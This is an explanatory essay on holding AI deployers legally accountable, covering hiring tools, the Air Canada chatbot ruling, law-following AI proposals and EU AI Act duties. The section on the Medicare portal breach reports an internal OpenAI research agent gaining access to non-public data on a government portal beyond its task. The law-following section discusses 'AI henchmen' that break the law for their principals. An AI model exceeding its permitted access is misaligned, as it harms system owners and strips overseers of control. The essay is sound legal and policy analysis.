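# Holding AI deployers to the law, and how oversight affects public trust in AI

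## Deployers, overseers and the public

Employers, banks and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a benefit. Holding these organisations to the law means that someone outside them can find out how they use a system, compare that use with legal limits, and impose consequences for a breach. Legislatures set the limits, and regulators, courts, auditors and ombudsmen check whether organisations comply. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) links this checking to public trust in AI. Most people cannot inspect the systems that affect them, but they may be able to rely on bodies that can.

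Suppose an employer with thousands of applicants for a few dozen jobs buys a tool that scores each application, and its recruiters read only those ranked near the top. One applicant scores low and gets a standard rejection letter. She never learns that software ranked her, so she does not think to ask what the score was based on or whether it was right.

AI hiring tools are in wide use. *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool* (Kulp, 2026) describes Eightfold, whose software scores candidates from zero to five for their fit with a job and whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal. In January 2026 a group of job seekers sued Eightfold, alleging that it gathered social media profiles, location data and other traces of their online activity, and gave them no chance to see or correct the result. Eightfold denies this and says it uses only data that candidates intentionally share or its customers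 provide, but neither side disputes that the software scores candidates. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the complaint also alleges that the software labelled people "team player" or "introvert" before any human had read their applications.

In the hiring case, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer, as Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines those terms. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is any person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. An employer that commissions its own ranking tool and runs it under its own name is both. The applicant is an affected person, someone the system helps the employer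 make a decision about. Recital 13 of the Act notes that a system's use may affect persons other than the deployer.

The remaining party is the oversight body, an institution outside the deployer with the power to examine what it does. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has looked into employers' use of automated hiring. In the United States, much of the scrutiny comes through the courts, where the defendant is often the provider. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday, which sells human resources software, must face claims that its AI tools screened out applicants at other companies. The National Law Review interprets the Workday and Eightfold cases together as the beginnings of a theory of vendor liability. Applicants may welcome such a theory, but it leaves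 open how far the employer is responsible for choosing the tool and acting on its scores.

Limits on employers also differ in how binding they are. A statute binds an employer whether or not it agrees. The Eightfold plaintiffs rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 55-year-old American statute on consumer reports. According to the National Law Review, this means they don't have to prove that the algorithm was biased, only that Eightfold compiled such reports without following the required procedures. Each wilful violation carries damages of $100 to $1,000. Regulators add detail through rules, which have legal force when a legislature has delegated the power to make them, and through guidance, which is less binding and explains how the regulator interprets the statute. For example, the draft guidance that accompanied the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment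 decisions* (2026) tells employers what the regulator expects of a lawful, fair and transparent automated decision.

A company can abandon a voluntary commitment, such as its own statement of AI principles, whenever it wants. In practice, the line between voluntary commitments and legal obligations is not sharp. The ICO wrote to 16 organisations that it thought likely to automate decisions about job seekers, and all 16 committed to act on its recommendations. A promise to a regulator that can enforce a statute is probably more reliable than the same promise on a corporate website.

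### What it takes to hold a deployer to account

People often use "accountability" to mean little more than decent behaviour. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 work on European government, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrower definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

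In the hiring case, the process starts when the employer tells the forum what the tool scores, how many applicants were turned away on the score alone, and why the employer considers this acceptable. The forum then questions the employer, which matters because a deployer's own account can be wrong in good faith. The ICO's *Key findings* on recruitment warned that some employers may believe their tools merely support human decisions when the tools could be making them. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes a stronger warning from the ICO, that many employers with automated recruitment are likely relying on decisions in which no human has a meaningful part. Such an employer could honestly report that its recruiters make every choice. The forum would discover the problem only by asking a follow-up question, such as how often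 a recruiter overrules the ranking.

Next the forum judges whether the conduct met the standard, and the verdict can be favourable. The last element is the consequences. Scholars have disagreed about whether these belong in the definition, since some consider reporting, justification and debate sufficient. Bovens includes them because he thinks the possibility of a penalty, even one never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish but still obtain redress for people. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to press the minister.

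Suppose that the employer does none of this and instead publishes a page of principles, promising that its use of AI in hiring will be fair, transparent and under human control. The public has some information, but the employer chose what to include and addressed it to no one in particular. Nobody can require the employer to answer further questions, and nobody has the authority to rule that recruiting from the top of a ranking broke the promise. Even if it did, the employer would face no consequences unless a statute made the false promise unlawful. More disclosure would not solve these problems. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability, because published information does not necessarily lead to scrutiny by a specific forum.

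Knowles and Richards make a similar complaint about the AI industry. They argue that its many published statements of AI ethics articulate values without indicating how anyone should put them into practice, and that a company that certifies itself asks the public to rely on its goodwill. This is fair, but it doesn't rule out every voluntary measure. Bovens allows that an actor can impose the obligation to account for its conduct on itself, for example through a voluntary audit. An employer that lets in an outside auditor, answers the auditor's questions and publishes an unfavourable verdict has met much of that obligation, but it can decline to repeat the audit next year. The ICO's own evidence has a little of the same problem, because it came from more than 30 employers that talked to the regulator voluntarily, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*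 (2026). Employers with more to hide may well have stayed away.

Bovens distinguishes five kinds of accountability by the forum to which it is owed. Political accountability is owed to elected representatives, parties and voters, and informally to the media. Legal accountability is owed to courts, and he considers it the least ambiguous kind because courts apply detailed standards. Administrative accountability is owed to auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen and independent supervisory authorities, such as data protection regulators. Professional accountability is owed to peers and disciplinary tribunals. Social accountability is owed to interest groups, clients and the public, but Bovens doubts that it always counts as accountability, since these groups often have no means of passing judgement or imposing consequences.

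He drew up this list for public bodies, and it fits private deployers unevenly. A government agency that uses an AI tool to rank job applicants answers to parliament through its minister, and an audit office or ombudsman may also examine it. A private employer using the same tool is outside that chain of accountability. A parliamentary inquiry might question it after a scandal, but it normally faces scrutiny from courts and regulators, and perhaps from a trade union or a newspaper.

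Forums face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. In the hiring case, the provider built the scoring model, a manager set the cut-off, and a recruiter sent the rejection. An outsider will struggle to work out who contributed what. Courts and administrative bodies often avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation accountable for the outcome. This is one practical reason to hold the deployer accountable rather than an individual inside it.

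### Trust, trustworthiness and use

If oversight works and the ranking tool treats applicants fairly, the employer's use of it is trustworthy, meaning that it deserves trust, but applicants may still not trust it. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects them to act acceptably, and people can trust a biased tool or withhold trust from a sound one. Knowles and Richards returned to this difference between trustworthiness and trust in a later bulletin for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. According to Lancaster University's *Trust and trustworthiness are essential for AI systems*, they warned that the measures regulators and standards bodies are adopting to make AI trustworthy may not increase trust, and that someone has to test whether they do.

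Growing use of AI does not mean growing trust in it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that 66% of respondents intentionally use AI regularly, while about half feel they do not understand AI or when and how it is used. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, according to IT Brief Australia's account of the same survey, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, so at least some regular users do not trust AI. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 on a slightly different question. Over the same period, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%, and the share without confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly stayed at 59%.

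People can choose whether to use a chatbot, but the rejected applicant had no choice about the ranking tool. Knowles and Richards consider her position typical: "The general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI." They contrast this with a model of trust that AI researchers had borrowed from the study of workplaces, in which one colleague forms a belief about another's ability, benevolence and integrity, decides whether to accept the risk of relying on them, and acts. The applicant can do none of this. She does not know the tool exists and lacks the expertise to assess it, so she forms no belief about it and cannot weigh the risk. Nor can she refuse to rely on it, because the employer has already decided to use it. She goes along with it all the same, and researchers call this "as if trust". If a provider cited millions of processed applications as proof of public acceptance,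 it would be counting people who, like her, never chose to use the tool.

The same reasoning explains why distrust fails as a market signal. Diners who distrust a restaurant eat elsewhere, and the restaurant improves or closes. But the ranking tool's customer is the employer. An applicant's distrust takes no revenue from the provider, and it does the employer no harm unless the applicant is prepared to stop applying for jobs. Knowles and Richards conclude that public distrust will not push companies to correct themselves. Many people seem to feel that the choice is not theirs. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 5,023 American adults in which 57% said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, 13% said they had a great deal or quite a bit, and 61% wanted more. The survey measured people's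 perceptions, not how much control they actually have.

Knowles and Richards's argument no longer applies to AI in general. In 2021 they could assume that few members of the public were consciously adopting AI. Now about half of American adults use chatbots, and they can switch to a competitor if they stop trusting one. The argument still holds where one party buys the system and another bears the result, as in hiring, lending and public benefits. Applicants who distrust such a system can sue, complain to a regulator, talk to a journalist or vote, but these responses work through institutions rather than the market, and applicants must first find out about the tool.

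Knowles and Richards hold that public trust in AI depends more on institutions than on anyone's understanding of a particular system. They argue that people will trust AI when they can see that rules exist and that capable overseers enforce them. In Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, Richards compares AI with food, aviation and medicines, which he argues people do not routinely worry about because they trust that a system regulates them and punishes breaches. The rival view is that people need reasons for the decisions that affect them, and that no regulator can accept a decision on their behalf. Erin Kistler, one of the Eightfold plaintiffs, expressed this view in a remark quoted by the National Law Review: "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me." She added that without feedback she could not address the issues. Knowles and Richards's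 account implies that trust should rise where people see enforcement, even if no one has explained a system to them. On the rival view, an applicant in Kistler's position would still have grounds for distrust under the strictest regulator, because she would not know why she was turned down.

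## Whether the law can hold an AI system to account, or only its operator

Someone has to answer for what an AI system does, and it is usually the deployer, which legal writers also call the operator. But an airline has tried to deny responsibility for its chatbot's advice, and some lawyers now want the law to impose duties on AI systems themselves.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues in *AI & Global Governance* (2018) that nobody should trust AI or treat it as responsible. She defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party is unsure what the other will do but believes its promises. AI is a set of techniques for building software, so it is not a peer to humans and they cannot trust it in this sense. She thinks they should not need to, because engineers can find out how likely a system is to perform its task, and the people behind it can answer for any damage. She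 rejects the excuse that AI is too complex or autonomous for such accountability. Banks and governments are made up of people who learn, act on their own and have brains far harder to inspect than software, yet societies have held these institutions accountable for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why.

Her definition of trust is narrow. Patients trust surgeons whose work they could never do themselves, and if trust means being willing to be vulnerable, people can trust a machine, wisely or not. But her argument about accountability doesn't depend on this definition. It rests on two other claims, that a penalty must matter to whoever receives it and that nobody should be able to shift responsibility onto a product.

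Bryson argues that legal deterrence works because people suffer when they lose status, liberty or property, and that nobody can yet build an AI system that such losses would deter as they deter humans or other social animals. On this view, fining the ranking tool would be pointless. But courts regularly fine companies, which don't suffer either, and when those fines work, it is because shareholders lose money and managers fear for their jobs. Bryson's claim therefore needs a small amendment, which is that a penalty has to affect someone who minds it. A fine on an AI system with its own bank account might affect nobody, which is why she says AI legal persons would be "the ultimate shell company". An employer could assign all liability for its ranking tool to the tool itself, leave the tool's account empty and keep using it.

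A proposal by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein challenges Bryson's claim more strongly. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises it, they would give AI systems secure property rights, so that systems with goals of their own could gain by trading with humans and would have less reason for conflict. If a system pursued goals that money could advance, taking its money might change its behaviour even if it felt nothing. Bryson limits her claim to what engineers can build "today", so she may not need to deny this. The shell company problem would remain, because an injured person could recover only what the system owned.

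She also expects that if courts accepted autonomy as an excuse, malicious companies would use it to escape liability for their own software. She would instead make organisations liable unless they could prove due diligence by documenting who wrote the code, how they tested it and how they monitored it in use. This would be a considerable change from an ordinary negligence case, in which the injured person has to prove carelessness.

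### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Even if some human must answer for an AI system, it may be hard to work out which one. This is Bovens's problem of many hands, which has a long history in computing. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The causes included software errors, missing hardware safety locks and inadequate testing, and no single person was responsible for all of them. Nissenbaum also warned against the habit of blaming the computer. One of her remedies was strict liability for defective consumer software, under which the producer pays even if no one can show who was careless.

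The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He started from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act on them. A programmer who writes a system's rules by hand has this control, but someone who trains a learning system may be unable to predict what it will do. Suppose the ranking tool learned from an employer's past hires to mark down applicants from one part of town. Nobody wrote that rule, and perhaps nobody at the provider or the employer could have expected it. On Matthias's account, even a complete investigation might find no one at fault, whereas several people were partly at fault in the Therac-25 case.

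Some philosophers deny that the gap exists. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argued that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies. A simpler reply is that the employer chose to use the tool knowing that it could not predict every output, so it can answer for that choice, much as a dog's owner answers for a bite that nobody predicted. This seems right for hiring, where biased rankings are a familiar danger, but it is less convincing when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm.

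In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the gap into four. They distinguish gaps in blame, in people's ability to explain their conduct to one another, in officials' ability to explain theirs to a public forum, and in the willingness of designers and users to take on the duty of preventing harm. The distinction is useful because the employer can be accountable even if none of its staff did anything blameworthy. It can still explain how it used the tool and compensate the applicants it wronged. The law already works this way when it makes employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work.

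The hardest cases may be those in which an AI system behaves much worse than anyone who used it. The Institute for Law & AI calls this a "responsibility gap" and gives the example of a system that uses criminal means to carry out an innocuous command. Holding the person who gave the command fully responsible would seem unjust.

When fault is unclear, blame may fall on whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person operating an automated system absorbs the blame, but this protects the technology and its makers. A recruiter who had to approve a thousand rankings without time to check them would be in this position if her employer named her as the responsible human.

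Good records can explain what a driverless car did without ensuring that the company is held criminally responsible. Bryson cites driverless cars as a success because, after each death, the world learned within a week what the car had perceived and the companies were held to account. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, only partly supports her argument. The records explained what the car had done, and Uber settled with the victim's family, but prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They did charge the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that she had been distracted by her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers.

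### Courts and legislatures

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known ruling on a company that denied responsibility for its AI system. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay.

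Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The description of the chatbot as a separate entity is Rivers's interpretation of the argument, although a BBC report attributed it to the airline and it has circulated in that form since. Rivers held that the chatbot was just a part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

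The decision is famous, but its legal weight is limited. It binds no other court, and an employee rather than a lawyer argued the airline's case. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of system the chatbot was, so Rivers did not have to consider one that learned or acted on its own. He also decided the case on negligence, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence.

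A California statute now bars the airline's argument, as Rivers understood it. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section therefore covers both providers and deployers. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee cited Air Canada's attempt at this defence but knew of no defendant who had won with it, so the law was a precaution.

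Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill because they feared courts would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system's behaviour. Amendments in September 2025 clarified that defendants may still present evidence on causation, on whether the harm was foreseeable and on how far someone else was at fault, and that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case.

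These exceptions are reasonable, but they leave room for both of the older problems. The deployer and the provider can each point to the other's share of the fault. Neither may argue that the AI acted by itself, but either may argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what it did, which is close to Matthias's gap. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed a test that avoids the question of foresight. As the Institute for Law & AI reports it, an AI system would count as unreasonable if it caused injury more often than all actors, human and AI, who engage in the same type of conduct. A court could then compare a ranking tool's record with those of recruiters and rival tools, if someone had collected the figures.

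In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots should eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission did not take up the idea. In October 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's AI Act places its duties on providers, deployers and other businesses in the supply chain, rather than on the AI systems themselves.

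### Agents built to obey the law

Legal persons have both rights and duties. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes to give AI agents only duties, making them "legal actors", its term for entities with duties but not necessarily rights. The proposal concerns systems that could match a human expert at anything a person can do at a computer. The law would require developers to design these agents to refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. The paper contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which serve their principal (the person or organisation they act for) and break the law whenever they expect it to be advantageous.

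The proposal is more modest than its title suggests. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, the law of civil wrongs. They accept that an agent might sometimes take a legal risk. They are also unsure whether to require law-following agents outside high-stakes settings such as government, where a deployer would have to show that an agent was law-following before getting permission to use it.

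O'Keefe and colleagues present the idea that AI agents should refuse to break the law as a complement to operator liability, which has clear weaknesses. Liability applies only after the harm, and it deters deployers only if they expect to pay. An agent loyal only to its deployer would avoid wrongs that were easy to detect and trace, but might commit others. Insurance weakens the incentive further. At a workshop, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz argued that liability makes insured companies safer only if insurers can price AI risks accurately or help reduce them. He and Josephine Wolff found that insurance does not seem to have improved cybersecurity practice much. Other participants were more optimistic about private companies, but few disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. Immunity rules often protect the state, and damages come out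 of public funds. A human official may still fear prison or disgrace, while an AI agent by default fears neither. Bryson concludes from this that only humans should answer for AI. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that humans should, but conclude that the agent must also refuse to break the law.

Giving AI agents legal duties could also make their deployers easier to sue. The doctrine that makes employers liable for their employees' torts applies only when an employee has committed one. To extend it to AI agents, as some scholars suggest, a court would have to find that the agent's own behaviour was tortious, which is much easier if the agent had a legal duty. Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, traces this reasoning to the existing law of agency. That law assumes that human agents must obey the law whatever their principals want,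 partly so that principals cannot profit by passing harms on to others.

Critics shared Bryson's worry that talk of an AI system's duties would draw attention away from its developers. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that calling an agent an actor more accurately describes what developers are doing, which is creating and directing something that can act, and that developers would have to answer for whether it follows the law. They compare the agent to a knife that could perceive an imminent murder and retract its blade. Requiring the knife to do so would seem reasonable and would not excuse the murderer. This reply is good in theory, but in practice a company whose agent had passed an official test might well cite the result in its defence, and courts would have to decide how much weight to give it.

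Others thought that giving AI agents legal duties but no rights would be unworkable. A fair finding that an agent had broken the law might require giving it a lawyer, an appeal and the defences open to a human. The Institute for Law & AI concedes that this "seems correct" and leaves open which rights agents would need. The problem is smaller if the duties serve as a design standard, because the provider or deployer would then be on trial and already has those rights. In Bovens's terms, an agent designed to meet that standard would be compliant rather than accountable, since it would not explain itself to a forum or face consequences.

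Many offences also depend on what the offender intended. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that courts cannot easily apply concepts such as intent to AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that an intention may largely consist of a plan or disposition to bring something about, which an agent could have without any inner experience. They add that lawmakers can choose the approach that best protects society without settling the metaphysics. *Legal Alignment* also raises a problem that seems harder to answer. Some actions that are harmless when a person takes them become harmful when AI systems take them at great speed or scale, so an agent could obey every existing law and still do damage.

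AI agents could also obey the law too strictly. Legislators write some laws expecting officials to enforce them selectively, and people resent perfect enforcement even of rules they support, such as speed limits. Agents that complied automatically could give rarely enforced rules an effect that nobody intended. An agent might also discriminate when refusing requests. For example, if it had learned that men commit more violent crime, it might refuse a man's request that it would have accepted from a woman. More basically, developers do not know how to make agents reliably do what their principals intend, let alone what the law requires, and a legal duty to build law-following agents would not by itself solve that problem.

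### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into a government website in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the events through documents released in the Australian parliament. The agent was an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

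OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company didn't tell Services Australia, which runs the portal, until September 10, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the email about 35 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email. The first notice to the victim came 83 days after the breach. Bryson was right that records make it possible to reconstruct what an AI system did, but these records belonged to OpenAI, and nobody outside the company could consult them or knew there was a reason to ask.

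The problem of many hands was not much of a problem here, because OpenAI had built the agent and was running it, which made it both provider and deployer. It did not try to blame the agent. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported its apology in late September. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to members of parliament while appearing before a committee on AI. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI had explained itself to a forum that could question it, but the committee could not punish it.

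It was less clear which law OpenAI might have broken. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges, as Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported in September. One candidate is the offence of unauthorised access to restricted data in Australia's Criminal Code, which requires that the offender intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI says the incident was unintentional. If so, prosecutors would struggle to find anyone with the required intent, although a human who did the same thing knowingly could be guilty. The case closely resembles the Institute for Law & AI's example of an AI system that uses criminal means to carry out an innocuous command. A statute like California's would not help prosecutors, since it applies to civil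 claims.

The agent was given lawful instructions but used unlawful methods, so a law-following agent would have refused to enter the portal. However, a rule that applied only to agents in public use would not have covered this agent, which OpenAI was running internally.

On November 10 the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident and accepted them all. It did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so the public cannot tell whether the reviewers thought OpenAI had committed an offence. Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) reported that companies would have to report hacks by their AI systems, but the recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. The government also plans legislation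 in 2027 and a dedicated regulator with what Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) called "significant penalties".

The review also set out options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) described as a possible change to the criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar offence for AI would come close to Bryson's rule that organisations are liable unless they prove due diligence, and prosecutors would not need to show that anyone at the company intended the harm. However, the bribery offence requires an associate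 to have committed a crime, which an AI agent cannot do under current law. Legislators would have to define the AI offence by what the agent did, or give agents legal duties of the kind O'Keefe and colleagues propose.

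## What the law requires of deployers

Australia is still deciding what to require of companies that use AI systems. The European Union set its main requirements in 2024, when the AI Act gave deployers duties separate from those of providers. Most of these duties do not apply yet. For now, employers in Europe and the United States that use AI to rank job applicants must mainly follow older laws on data protection and discrimination.

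### The hiring employer under the AI Act

The Act bans a few practices, imposes its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems and does not regulate most other software. A system is high-risk if it is a safety part of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or if Annex III lists its use. The listed uses include credit scoring, exam marking and hiring, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people. The ranking tool profiles people, so it is high-risk.

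Most of a deployer's duties are in Article 26. The employer's first duty, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, is to use the tool according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions describe the score as an aid to sorting and warn against rejecting anyone on the score alone, an employer that automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off would break the Act, however accurate the scores are. The weakness of this duty is that the provider writes the standard, so vague instructions require little of the employer.

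The employer must also assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter with no time to check the rankings probably lacks that support. She is in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a system she had little control over. The duty falls on the employer, who can't meet it just by naming her as the responsible human. But the article sets no minimum time per decision, so regulators and courts will have to decide what counts as real oversight.

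The employer must make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, but only to the extent that it controls them. The provider chose the data that trained the ranking model, so those are the provider's responsibility. But if the employer uploads records of its own successful hires for the tool to match, it is responsible for those records, and if nearly all of them are of men under 35, they are probably not representative enough.

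Once the tool is running, the employer must monitor it. If the employer has reason to think that the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the national authority without undue delay, and stop using the tool. It must also immediately report any serious incident, which the Act defines to include a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. However, an employer will notice discrimination only if it looks for it, and Article 26 does not require it to compare rejection rates between groups unless the provider's instructions do. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, allows deployers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, but does not oblige them to do so.

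The employer must keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. It may not control them if the tool runs on the provider's servers, but the provider has a similar duty. Six months is also short for an applicant who does not know that software ranked her, because the logs might be gone if she finds out a year later.

Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform its workers and their representatives. A separate paragraph of Article 26 requires deployers to inform anyone, including job applicants, about whom a listed system makes or helps to make decisions. The rejected applicant in the hiring case would therefore learn that a tool had ranked her. Article 26 does not entitle her to the score or the reasons for it, though another article gives some people a right to an explanation.

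Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended text, says the deployer must describe how, how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how humans will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must then send the results to the national authority. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that score people's credit or price their life or health insurance. An ordinary private employer that ranks job applicants with AI is exempt, but a city council using the same tool would have to assess it. A bank would have to assess its loan software but not its hiring software.

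Under Article 25, an employer can also become a provider without meaning to if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case is probably the most common. A manager who sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs may have given it a high-risk purpose its maker never intended. The employer would then owe a provider's duties, which include technical documentation, quality management and an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but not if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Without that help, an employer that ignored the restriction would struggle to comply.

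The Act's transparency rules in Article 50 help the applicant only in some cases. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, deployers must tell people when they use systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits. They must also label deepfakes and, unless a human has reviewed it, AI-written text on matters of public interest. An employer that advertised jobs with a realistic AI video of an invented employee might have to label it. If a chatbot interviewed applicants, its provider would have to design it so that applicants knew it was AI. A tool that scores CVs in the background does none of these things, so Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell applicants about it.

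Article 99 sets the maximum fines. A deployer that breaches Article 26 or Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. The maximum rises to €35 million or 7% for using a banned system, and falls to €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. The €15 million maximum does not cover Article 27, so member states set their own penalties for failing to carry out an impact assessment.

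### What applies now, and the case for waiting

The high-risk rules for hiring were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable for deployers. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it on July 8. It appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 and entered into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

| Date | What applies to deployers |
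|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including emotion recognition at work; support for staff AI literacy, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50 |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on using AI to create intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Articles 25, 26 and 27 for listed uses such as hiring and credit |
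| August 2, 2028 | The same articles, where relevant, for AI in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Final date for systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations against treating the regulation as a broad pause. That warning is right for a company that publishes deepfakes or has a provider's duties for a chatbot, but more of the duties are delayed for the employer with the ranking tool. In December 2026, the employer must support its staff's understanding of AI and avoid the banned practices, such as using software that infers applicants' emotions in video interviews. The Act does not yet require it to tell applicants about the tool, keep the tool's logs or appoint a competent overseer.

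The argument for the delay is that the standards providers needed were not ready. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and European standards bodies were late in turning them into technical specifications that providers could follow. Many of the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were also not in place on time. According to the regulation's recitals, keeping the original date would have raised costs without good reason. A provider that guessed how much bias testing was enough might have had to start again once the standard appeared.

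This argument is much stronger for providers than for deployers. A deployer doesn't need a technical standard to tell an applicant that software will rank her, or to keep a log for six months. Deployers do depend on providers for usable instructions, so some deployer duties would have been awkward to apply before the providers' duties. But the EU could have kept the original date for the duty to inform applicants instead of delaying it by 16 months.

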